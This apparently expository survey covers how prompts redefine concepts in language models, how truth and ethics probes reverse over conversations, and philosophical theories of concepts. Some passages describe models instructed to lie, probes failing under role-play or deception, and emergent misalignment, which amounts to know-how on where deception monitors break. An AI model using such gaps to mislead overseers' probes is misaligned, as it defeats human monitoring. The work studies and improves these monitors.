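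The second arrangement only loosely resembles a tree. In larger trees made from unrelated nouns, parents and their children had the least similar vectors of any pairs, whereas a map of the tree would put them close together. The vectors mainly reflected each word's level, and David and Fomin don't claim that the vectors reproduced the whole tree.

A model could also sort the days of a seven-day tree into its three levels by recording only whether each day appears in the rule as a parent, a child, or both. The day at the top appears only as a parent, the middle two as both, and the bottom four only as children. This shortcut works less well for a tree of 31 nouns with five levels, because the words in the three middle levels all appear as both parent and child. The scores for that tree were still +0.73 for Gemma-31B and +0.63 for Qwen-27B.

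### Replacing one day with another

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the models' answers depended on the new order. They asked the models which day came one step after a given day, such as Monday. While the model processed the question, they replaced the vector at "Monday" with the vector for another day, taken from a prompt with the same order.

Using the new order from the earlier example, replacing Monday with Saturday should have these effects:

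| Order set by the prompt | Answer for Monday | Expected answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| New | Friday | Wednesday |
| Ordinary | Tuesday | Sunday |

In Gemma-31B, the answer matched this prediction every time under both kinds of order, across 42 pairs of days and two new orders. The successor from the other order came up about one time in seven, as expected by chance. A random vector of the same length also changed the answer to the predicted day only at chance rate.

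David and Fomin call this a crossover, because the same kind of replacement leads to different answers depending on the order in the prompt. Gemma-12B and Qwen-27B also showed it clearly. In the smallest Gemma model, the replacement worked up to 90% of the time with the new order but never with the ordinary one. That model may answer questions about the ordinary week in a different way.

The crossover shows that the model doesn't take the answer from a table of weekdays fixed in training, but not that it uses the ring. The rule lists each day next to its successor, so an induction head could find "Saturday" in the list and copy what follows. The patch would redirect that search just as well as it would redirect movement around a ring.

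The replacement vector might even have contained the answer already. It came from a prompt with the same rule, so attention could have added "Wednesday" to the vector at "Saturday" before the researchers moved it. Another of their tests is evidence against this. When they replaced the vector for the number of steps instead of the day, Gemma-31B gave the answer for the new number every time, and Qwen-27B did so 96% of the time. The test covered only questions that the models could answer for both numbers, but it suggests that the models combined the day with the number of steps rather than just reading a finished answer from the day's vector.

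### Answers that need more than one step

If a model could use the ring as a map, moving two or three steps should be little harder than moving one. Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B always answered correctly for one step in the new order. But when they answered directly, their accuracy across questions with one to six steps was only 57% and 44%, which implies about 48% and 33% on questions with more than one step. Both models were nearly perfect at every number of steps in the ordinary week, so their errors in the new order did not come from an inability to count.

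When the prompt told the models to work through the order one step at a time, accuracy rose to 100% for Gemma-31B and 99% for Qwen-27B. David and Fomin propose that the model builds the whole arrangement before it answers but can move through it only one step at a time. A model could also get the same results without building the arrangement, by looking up each successor in the prompt. Under either explanation, the low accuracy when the models answered directly resembles the gap that Lepori and colleagues found between representing a grid and using it.

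### The ordinary order survives at the word itself

All the RSA scores for new orders come from the end of the prompt. David and Fomin still found the ordinary order when they measured Gemma-31B at the word for the day. Between that word and the end of the sentence, the ordinary order weakened and the new one replaced it.

The rule came before the day in the question, so attention could have carried information about the new order into the day's vector, but it evidently didn't rearrange the vectors for the seven days.

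Varying the ordinary text before a weekday also leaves the arrangement of the days at that word largely unchanged. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took thousands of short web page excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. In Llama-3.1-8B, different excerpts moved the vectors for all seven days together but mostly preserved their arrangement. Removing this shared shift reduced the scatter among vectors for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. Gupta and colleagues didn't redefine the week, but their result suggests that the arrangement at the word itself is hard to change.

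Whether the rule has changed the concept of a weekday therefore depends on which position in the prompt one examines. The model seems to have kept its ordinary concept at "Monday" but replaced it at the end of the sentence. David and Fomin give priority to the end because the model produces its answer from there. Yet their patching experiment shows that the answer also depends on the vector at "Monday", at least in the middle layers. Perhaps the vector at "Monday" identifies the day and the model relates that day to the order in the prompt only later, in which case neither position contains the whole concept.

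### The new order or the coming answer?

The model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next word, so that vector may reflect the coming answer more than the concept of the day in the question. David and Fomin estimate that the model commits to its answer by about 70% of the way through the layers, and they measured the ring slightly later, at 75%.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a late ring of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B with the ordinary calendar. To work out which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the sum from the prompt "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". It used the same method for weekdays.

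The model had combined its two inputs by layer 18 of 32, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a ring at the last position until layers 22 to 25. The model represented its answer on that ring but did not use the ring to compute it. David and Fomin used other models, but their measurement at three-quarters of the depth would correspond to layer 24 in this one.

However, a vector that contained only the correct answer would not produce David and Fomin's result. They averaged over one to six steps, so the correct answers for each day were the other six days. The average for Monday, for example, would contain every day except Monday. After centring, the distances between these averages would be the same as those between the answer words. These distances would follow the new order only if the model had already rearranged the answer words.

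Uncertain or wrong answers could produce the ring more easily. If the model partly favours days close to the right answer in the new order, neighbouring days would have similar mixtures of likely answers, and their averages would form a ring, much as mixing neighbouring words produced a map in Arditi's toy model. This could happen even with one-step questions, which gave a score of +0.67 on their own. Gemma-31B always answered these correctly, but the days it ranked second and third might still be neighbours of the answer.

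The order in which the rule mentions the days could also affect the geometry. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* found that, in the later middle layers, the vector at the last position encodes the place in the list of the stated fact that a question is about. In still later layers, the vector contains the content of the answer. David and Fomin's rule lists the days in the new order, so a model that encoded only each day's place in the list would have vectors that partly matched that order.

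Unlike a ring, though, a list has two ends. When the rule was a plain list, the last and first days in Gemma-31B were about 2.1 times as far apart as typical neighbouring days. Mentioning those two days together without saying that one followed the other made no real difference, but stating that the last day led back to the first reduced the ratio to 1.1. A day's position in the list therefore can't fully explain the ring in Gemma-31B. The evidence is weaker for Qwen-27B, where the ratio fell only from 2.0 to 1.4.

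David and Fomin address the worry about the coming answer mainly with prompts that don't ask about the order. After stating the rule, these prompts just mention a day or include it in a short story. In Gemma-31B, the new order still scored 0.52 higher than the ordinary order after a mention and 0.46 higher after a story. In Qwen-27B, it scored 0.41 higher in both cases. The new order is therefore present even when the model doesn't have to name the next day.

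The reply is only partly convincing. The difference in Gemma-31B was 0.90 with questions about steps, and it fell by almost half without them. The rule also explains what "steps after" a day means, so the model may prepare for a question about steps even when the prompt doesn't include one. A stronger test would state the new order in passing, within a longer text on another subject, and then mention a day in a sentence unrelated to calendars.

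### Why a rule and examples gave different results

The results of the two weekday experiments differ at least partly because of where the researchers read the vectors. Park and colleagues averaged the vectors at the words for the days. David and Fomin also found the ordinary order at those words, even though they had stated a rule. David and Fomin's results differ from Park and colleagues' mainly at the end of the prompt.

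The studies also tested different sets of models. Park and colleagues used only Llama-3.1-8B, which failed to adopt the new order in David and Fomin's test. If David and Fomin had also tested only that model, a rule would have looked no more effective than examples.

A stated rule may still work differently from examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 50 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each kind of prompt, the study identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the model performing the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, only four heads were in the top 20 for both. This makes it plausible that rules and examples also work differently for redefinitions, but the tasks didn't include any, so the study doesn't show that rules are better at overriding a word's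 ordinary meaning.

Examples may also be less effective at producing an arrangement that goes against what the model learned in training. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences in two groups, defined by a direction in the models' own vectors. The models learned the groups well if their vectors already varied a lot along that direction, and the groups then moved apart in the last layer. If the vectors varied little along it, the models still did poorly after hundreds of examples. This could explain why the ordinary ring persisted when Park and colleagues used examples. But Xiong and colleagues never stated the grouping as a rule, so it isn't clear whether a rule would have avoided the same limit.

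Even two prompts that both rely on examples can change a model's vectors in different ways. Hosseini and colleagues measured how sharply the path from one token's vector to the next bends in Gemma-2-27B. When the prompt was a walk on a grid, the path became straighter and the model's predictions improved as the context grew. When the prompt consisted of questions and answers, more examples did not consistently straighten the path through the answers, even on tasks the model got right. These tasks had no ordinary order to override.

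## How probes for truth and ethics change during a conversation

The text before a question can also affect how a model represents broad categories such as "true" and "ethical". In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on questions with no earlier text, then applied them at successive points in a conversation. By the end of some conversations, the truth probe classified false answers as true and true answers as false. This happened mainly for questions about the conversation's topic.

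### Measuring whether a probe separates true from false

A language model wrote yes-or-no questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe that only detected the word "yes" would do no better than chance. Some questions were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

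The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the model had given that answer. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This let them measure how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 90% of the general questions. It gives each answer a score, φ, which is positive if the probe classifies the answer as true and negative if it classifies it as false. The *margin* summarises the scores for a set of questions:

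margin = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [φ(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>) − φ(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup>)]

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup> is the true answer to question *q*<sub>*i*</sub> and *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup> is the false one. Suppose a probe gives these invented scores to the answers to two questions:

| Question | True answer, before | False answer, before | True answer, after | False answer, after |
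|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | +3 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Is the Sun a star? | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The margin is 5 + 3 = 8 before the conversation and −3 + 1 = −2 after it. Its sign changes even though the probe still scores the true answer to the second question higher. So a negative margin means the probe is wrong on balance, though it may still be right about some questions.

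The margin also doesn't reflect changes that affect both answers equally. If every score fell by 4, the probe would classify all the answers as false, but the margin would stay the same. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in one of the real conversations, where scores fell for both true and false answers.

### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt. The user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two examples of reversed answers followed. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

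The truth probe's margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. The probe should have kept working, because this prompt only sets an answer rule, like the one that swaps yes and no for "planet". A probe trained on ethical questions reversed too. Both reversals also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true answer because developers train models to answer factually. They trained a new probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. In both cases, they labelled the answers by whether they were factually true, so a probe that detected the expected answer would get many of its training examples wrong. They used this more robust probe for the main tests.

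### Conversations that reverse the probe

One of the conversations was an earlier published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, which another language model wrote, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers put each conversation in the prompt as though Gemma had written the assistant's replies.

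The new probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, but its margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's own accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
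| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness result is harder to interpret because the researchers counted "no" as the true answer to whether the model has conscious experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras questions were meant to be less ambiguous. After the chakras conversation, Gemma also made more mistakes about its own identity, so the effect wasn't limited to that topic.

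The researchers got similar results when they held a comparable conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, instead of replaying someone else's words. The reversal seemed to depend on model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context.

The probe's readings could also change back quickly. In one script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user revealed that the conversation had been an evaluation, and the assistant criticised its earlier replies. The readings for chakras questions then moved substantially back towards the true answers, but the margin was still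 no better than chance. The margin for general facts shrank even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a probe can become less reliable without a matching change in the model's answers.

Stories had much less effect. The readings barely changed after the assistant wrote a story about a civilisation inside the Sun at the user's request. They changed more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as Gemma, but still far less than in the conversations.

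### Three explanations

The model could come to accept that chakras are real without changing its standard of truth, just as someone can suppose that Pluto is as heavy as Earth without redefining "planet". A new standard might, for example, count a statement as true if it fits a spiritual outlook, and the model would have to apply that standard to other statements as well.

Alternatively, the standard may have stayed the same while the model played a character who makes false claims. The probe would then detect what is true according to the character.

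It is also possible that the probe only ever measured some other property that usually goes with truth, such as being what the model is expected to say or fitting the text so far.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The standard of truth changed | Readings change wherever the old and new standards disagree, and the model reasons by the new one |
| The model is playing a role | Readings follow the character and change when the role changes, while the model keeps access to the ordinary answer |
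| The probe measures something else | Readings reverse whenever that property and truth come apart, even if the model still represents the truth in another way |

The probe readings changed with each speaker in the two-sided argument, which is evidence against a lasting change of standard. There is also evidence against a broad change, because readings for general facts stayed stable. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, which would also explain why clearly framed fiction had so little effect.

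However, a probe that detected what the current speaker is expected to assert would give much the same results. Training on opposite day made the probe robust to one kind of reversed answer, but it could still be detecting some other property that correlates with truth. The second and third explanations can both be right, since a model may play a role while the probe detects what that role requires.

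### Probes that detect something other than truth

A probe can be almost perfect on its training task and still detect the wrong property. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on the original statements, but on the negated statements they systematically labeled true ones false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

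*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found in four models that unrelated context can also change a probe's reading of a statement. It also found that moving a premise's representation along the probe's direction partly determined where a related statement fell. This would help explain the pattern in the conversations. Once a model represents one claim about chakras as true, it may come to represent related claims as true, while its representations of claims about sound in a vacuum stay the same.

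One theory of how models come to represent truth could explain this kind of dependence on context. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that this pattern is enough to produce a truth direction in a one-layer model. But the simplest version of the theory predicts that a conversation full of falsehoods would also change the probe's readings for general facts, and those readings hardly changed. For the theory to fit this result, the model would have to track which topics the text is unreliable about.

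### Whether the ordinary answer survives

If a model is only playing a role, it should still represent the ordinary answer internally. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with historical figures. A model playing Darwin, for instance, might assert that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". The paper compared false claims that each figure would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. When a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to play the figure, a truth probe's scores for the two kinds of claim differed only slightly, and the claims the figure would have believed did not move into the "true" region.

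The model's behaviour was consistent with this. Even after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model defended only 14.2% of the figure's false beliefs when challenged, but 64.9% of the beliefs still considered true. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

Training that causes *emergent misalignment* had a larger effect than training in character. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, misbehaves much more widely. This training raised the scores of claims that denied or defended historical atrocities by 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training in character had raised the scores of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. Probes of this kind can therefore detect larger changes than the one training in character produced.

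These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. The difference may come from what the assistant had already said. In the chakras conversation, it had made claims about chakras, whereas a description of Darwin need not mention the aether. A probe that partly detects agreement with earlier text would produce both results. One could test this by having "Darwin" defend the aether for several turns before taking the reading. The position of the statement is a less likely explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues placed it in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues took their reading at the model's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored statements in the model's own turn.

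Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured the direction from false to true statements at each layer, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers that separated true from false, then diverged until they were almost opposite in the later layers. When the model is told to lie, a probe trained on honest prompts could therefore classify statements correctly at one layer and get them backwards at another.

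This suggests that the model first retrieves the true answer, then transforms it to follow the instruction. The same rotation appeared when the model described an object's position from another person's point of view, so it isn't specific to lying. Copying the activity of a few attention heads from the lying run into the honest one increased both the rotation and the tendency to lie. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

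Lampinen and colleagues found a different pattern across layers. In Gemma, the readings for topic questions were already reversed at the depth where the probe first became reliable, about a third of the way through the model, and they stayed reversed in later layers. The model therefore doesn't seem to start with a true answer and flip it at the end. However, the two studies used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues took their readings after the answer had appeared.

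When a probe works under instructions to lie, it may still be unclear which property it detects. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained separate probes for truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and all of them could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". But when the model lies successfully, its answer is the opposite of the correct one, so a probe that detects either answer can predict the other.

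### Ethics and political personas

A changed standard is more plausible for ethics than for truth. People who disagree about whether fraud decided an election can share a standard of truth and disagree about the evidence, while those who disagree about gun ownership may apply different criteria for what is acceptable.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond as either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and compared the results with those from an empty system prompt. They trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applied them unchanged to the models with personas. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes stayed accurate on ordinary moral questions under both personas. But for actions that conservatives typically endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to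 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe. The outputs of probes for truth also shifted on controversial factual claims.

The personas also changed how concepts related to one another. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. This relationship reversed under the conservative persona and almost disappeared without a system prompt. To test whether these relationships affected the model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the model's activations along one dimension, such as soft to hard, and measured how its ratings changed along another, such as good to bad. Under each persona, that persona's own pattern of relationships predicted these side effects better than the other persona's did.

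The model may have switched to another set of moral criteria, or it may have been preparing the answer that a conservative or liberal would give. The researchers took their readings at the last token before the reply, where a vector can reflect the coming answer. The new order of the weekdays also appeared at this token. One could distinguish the two explanations by asking each persona about unfamiliar cases that two sets of moral criteria would classify differently, and on which no party has a well-known position.

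### When steering works in the opposite direction

Lampinen and colleagues could not easily test whether the representations behind their margin affect the model's answer, because they measured those representations after the answer was in the prompt. They also note that asking a question might change the role the model is playing.

They did, however, try to steer the model by adding a vector to its activations just before it answered. They chose a direction that made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier text. After the chakras conversation, pushing in the same direction made "no" more likely for questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely for questions about consciousness. An intervention can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts, but this is little evidence about the margin, which comes from a different direction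 at a different token.

The reversal in the chakras result suggests that the conversation had changed how the model used the steering direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a simpler account, in which steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds that the model will act according to a concept, such as a persona, and examples in the prompt add further evidence. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log odds. If they start at −4, the probability rises from 2% to 12%, but if earlier examples have raised them to −1, it rises from 27% to 73%. This account would not predict the reversal, because in it context changes the size of steering's effect but never its sign.

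### Changing beliefs and tools that assume stable features

Models can change what they say over a long context even without staged role-play. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after activities such as debating and reading. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 (since replaced) had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts, but only 10.8% after doing its own research. The actions the models chose in simulated tasks also changed.

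The reading task gave the models no character to play, so role-play can't easily explain all of these changes. But Geng and colleagues measured only stated positions and actions, and a model may shift its position because it has read new arguments. Their results therefore don't show whether the models' standards or any probe readings changed.

The problem also affects *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for breaking each activation into a small number of "features", each ideally standing for one concept. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard training method implicitly assumes that the features at each position are independent of those at earlier positions, and that the number of features needed stays roughly constant. In real models, activations became more complex as the text went on, and the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variation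 at one position.

Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into a part that earlier text predicts and a part that is new. Applying this split to the chakras conversation might show whether the reversal comes from the accumulated context or from how the model processes the new question. The split alone would not show whether either part represents truth.

### What an examiner can still rely on

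An examiner can check a probe during a conversation by including questions about the topic with known answers, and scoring both answers to each question at the same point in the conversation. General facts are not a reliable check, because the probe's readings on them can look normal while its readings on the topic are reversed. If the margin for the topic questions has turned negative, the probe's readings on related questions can't be trusted either.

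Training probes on more varied contexts also helps. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical or logical truth, transferred well to other kinds. But these probes did little better than chance when models changed their answers to agree with a user, or when the prompt asked for dishonest statements. A probe trained on all of these cases worked on each of them. Steering along a shared direction slightly worsened a model's preference for correct answers, so a direction that is useful for monitoring may not be useful for control. Ying and colleagues also warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

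According to *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements work fairly well on short conversations that end in a lie, but less well when the lie comes earlier. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a method that finds a truth direction without labelled answers. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

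Reading several layers can reveal more than reading one. Yang and colleagues used the changes in activations from layer to layer to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. Their accuracy was 90%, or 77% when the instructions had new wording, compared with 33% for guessing.

Researchers can also challenge a model's claim and ask questions that depend on it, as Sturgeon and colleagues did. Their fine-tuned models had about a 7% probability of defending a false claim with a low probe score and a 27% probability of defending one with a high score. Probe scores and responses to challenges agree often enough to support each other, but neither can replace the other.

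The simplest check is to ask the same question in a new conversation. The earlier conversation hasn't changed the model's weights, so the model should answer as it did before that conversation. Gemma answered none of the chakras questions correctly at the end of that conversation, but answered 77.8% of them correctly with no earlier text. This check only shows how the model answers without the context, so an examiner who wants to know how it will behave later in the same conversation has to test it there.

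## One concept with fixed criteria, or several set by context

If a model applies a word by different standards in different prompts, it might have one concept with flexible criteria or several concepts that share a word. Philosophers and psychologists have long debated which is true of people, and some of their accounts suggest tests for models.

### Is there anything to decide?

We can represent a concept with fixed criteria as a single function, *f*(*x*). If the criteria depend on the context *c*, we need a family of functions, one for each context. For example, if one prompt defines an adult as someone aged 18 or over and another sets the age at 21, a 19-year-old is an adult only in the first prompt.

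But we can always rewrite such a family as one function with two inputs, *F*(*x*, *c*). This works even if the verdicts in different contexts have nothing in common, because *F* could be a table with an entry for every person in every context. A language model is already a single function, since the same weights turn every prompt into probabilities for the next token. So whether it has one concept or several might seem to be only a choice of notation.

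The choice matters when we ask how the model computes *F*, because some methods rule out verdicts that others allow. Suppose a model has to sort five people, aged 14, 16, 17, 19 and 22, into adults and non-adults, which can be done in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If the model compares each person's age with a minimum set by the context, only six of these are possible, because anyone older than an adult must also be an adult. If it looks up its verdicts in a table, all 32 are possible. A model that compares ages should also be able to use a minimum it has never seen applied to "adult", such as 17, whereas a table would have no entry for it.

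So a claim that a model has one concept with variable criteria should at least imply that the model generalises to new redefinitions. It should also imply that the model uses some component in every context:

*F*(*x*, *c*) = *g*(*h*(*x*), *c*)

Here *h* might represent a person's age, and *g* might compare that age with the context's minimum. The equation alone proves nothing, because *h* could copy *x*. Researchers would have to find the component inside the model and show that changing it affects the verdicts in every context.

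The claim that a word's ordinary meaning has a special status needs more evidence. The model should give much the same verdicts across many prompts that don't specify a meaning for the word, and it should return to those verdicts when a stipulated meaning no longer applies.

### Stored in advance or built for the moment

Machery (2010), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, defines a concept as a body of information in long-term memory that people use by default in most of their higher thinking about something. They use the rest of what they know about it only when they need it. For example, people who read "A cheetah can outrun a man" don't think of day-old cheetahs or cheetahs with arthritis, although a man could outrun those.

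The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in the 1980s that people construct concepts as they need them. Some of the evidence was that people's judgments of what is typical change with context. They judge cows and goats to be typical animals when a sentence is about milking, and horses and mules when it is about riding. They also rate how typical birds are differently when they take the point of view of someone from China. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, extended the idea to all concepts and word meanings and suggested that their stability may be an illusion. The view is still influential. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, use it to reinterpret research on how languages affect thought.

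Machery replies that much of this evidence doesn't show a change of concept. The sentence about milking involves a different category, animals that people milk, and asking people to take someone else's point of view means asking them to set their own concept aside. When the same people rated the same items on two occasions, their ratings correlated at about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 between different people.

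Barsalou also found in his own experiments that some information comes to mind in any context. People took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after a sentence about a skunk under a willow as after one about a smell. But they took longer to confirm that one can walk on a roof after a sentence about renovation than after one about a repairman's weight. Machery explains both results by proposing that people first retrieve the default information and then adapt it to the situation.

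This two-step account fits the interference in redefinition experiments well. A prompt can redefine "doctor" as "forest", but the default information about doctors still favours "hospital". The main difficulty is identifying a model's default. A prompt with no redefinition is still a context, so the default has to be whatever is common to many such prompts. The account is disputed even for people, since *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* denies that they use default information in most higher thinking and argues that they have several concepts of the same category.

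The best argument for applying Barsalou's view to models is that a model computes its vectors afresh for each prompt. But it uses the same weights each time, so there is also something stable to explain. *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* (Hernández-Conde, 2017) distinguishes the concept people store from the concept they use on a particular occasion. The stored concept could be stable while the one in use varies, so the two sides may partly be describing different stages.

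Machery also offers a test for whether someone has one concept or two. Two pieces of information belong to different concepts if they lead to conflicting judgments and the person treats both judgments as equally authoritative. For instance, someone might believe that grandmothers have grey hair and that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. The first belief might lead them to judge that a young-looking woman isn't a grandmother. If they drop that judgment on learning that her child is a parent, both beliefs can belong to one concept.

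By this test, most stipulations would give a model a second concept. If asked whether a 17-year-old is an adult, the model could reasonably reply that she is under the prompt's definition but not under the usual one, and that both answers are correct. A stipulation gives no reason to think the usual answer was mistaken. However, the test relies on the model's account of its own judgments, which may not match how it reached them.

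### A constant rule or a new word

A word can also have one constant meaning that picks out different things in different contexts. "I" always refers to whoever is speaking, so "I was insulted yesterday" makes a different claim when someone else says it, or when the same person says it a day later. Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, calls the constant rule the word's *character* and what the word contributes on an occasion its *content*. Character is a function from contexts to contents, and content is a function from circumstances to the things the word applies to. For a word that describes objects, we could write:

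*F*(*x*, *c*, *w*) = 1 if *x* is in [character(*c*)](*w*), and 0 otherwise

Here *c* is the context in which someone uses the word, and *w* is the real or imagined situation they are describing. Distinguishing the two separates a redefinition, which changes the word's content, from a supposition, which keeps the content and changes *w*. In Kaplan's example, "I wish I were not speaking now," the words "I" and "now" refer to the actual speaker and time, even though the speaker is silent in the situation wished for.

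This account is attractive because it lets someone learn a rule once and apply it in new contexts. But Kaplan allows this kind of variation only for words such as "I", "here" and "now". In his theory, most other words have a fixed character, meaning that their content is the same in every context.

Kaplan says that a speaker who gives an expression a new meaning, even for a single occasion, creates a new word. On this view, we have to decide which word someone has uttered before we can apply any rule of meaning. Kaplan asks whether every expression would otherwise count as context-sensitive, just because it might have been a groan. These remarks come from a discussion of proper names that Kaplan considered cutting, and Kaplan does not apply them to redefined nouns. If they do extend to nouns, a prompt that makes 17 the minimum age for an adult introduces a second word spelled "adult".

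Synonyms could help to decide between these interpretations. If the prompt supplies a new context to an existing rule, "grown-up" should now include 17-year-olds too, because words with the same meaning should follow the same rule. If the prompt creates a new word, "grown-up" should stay as it was. The result would be clearest if "grown-up" didn't change, because if it did, the model might have guessed that the writer was using the two words interchangeably.

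### A concept without fixed criteria

Even before anyone redefines a word, its ordinary meaning may not have one set of criteria. In *Meaning's Role in Truth*, Travis (1996) imagines two people calling the same squash ball round. Pia says it while watching what shape the ball takes as it rebounds, and she is wrong because the impact has squashed it into an oval. Alf says it to Fiona, who has never seen the game and has asked what shape the ball is. He is right, because squash balls are round and rugby balls aren't. The words have the same meaning in both cases, and the ball could be in the same condition.

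Travis concludes that the truth of a statement depends partly on the occasion on which someone makes it. He rejects the view that there is no fact about whether the ball is round, because the same would then hold for every similar use of the sentence, and some of those uses are clearly true or false. The answer also cannot depend on how the person judging the statement views roundness, since two people could then give opposite verdicts on Pia's statement and both be right.

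On this view, a speaker can express one concept whose conditions for correct application vary. In *Occasion-Sensitivity*, Travis (2008) defends this as a general account of language. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, Travis denies that a description's meaning, even together with specifiable features of the occasion, determines whether the description is true.

Travis's claim is about which answers are correct, not which answers someone will give, so it can apply to a language model even though the model's output depends on a prompt that we can specify completely. The claim matters to experimenters because they have to write an answer key. Most squash balls at rest have a small dent where the dot is, so even a dictionary definition of "round" doesn't settle every question about whether a squash ball is round.

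The account explains ordinary variation without inventing a new sense of "round" for each conversation. It is hard to test, though, because it doesn't predict which features of an occasion will matter. An experimenter could still give a model Pia's and Fiona's situations. If the model judges the same sentence false in one and true in the other, a single function *f*(*x*) can't describe how the model ordinarily uses "round".

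### Inferences and changing the subject

We can also tell what a model means by a word from its reasoning. The philosophers Ned Block and Gilbert Harman defended versions of the view that a word's meaning depends on its role in thought, including the evidence that leads people to apply it and the conclusions they draw from it. On this view, a model that repeats a new definition but keeps reasoning from the old one has not fully adopted the new one.

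It is hard to decide which inferences determine a word's meaning. If they all do, supposing that Pluto is as heavy as Earth changes the meaning of "Pluto", and we can no longer distinguish suppositions from redefinitions. If only some do, we need a reason for choosing them. A stipulation helps by identifying one inference that must change. It may leave others open, as when a prompt redefines the minute as longer but doesn't specify whether the hour changes too.

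Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague concepts with more exact ones that would be more useful in science. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that an exact replacement can't solve a philosophical puzzle about the everyday concept, because it changes the subject. Similarly, a model's correct use of a new definition of "planet" may reveal little about its ordinary concept of a planet.

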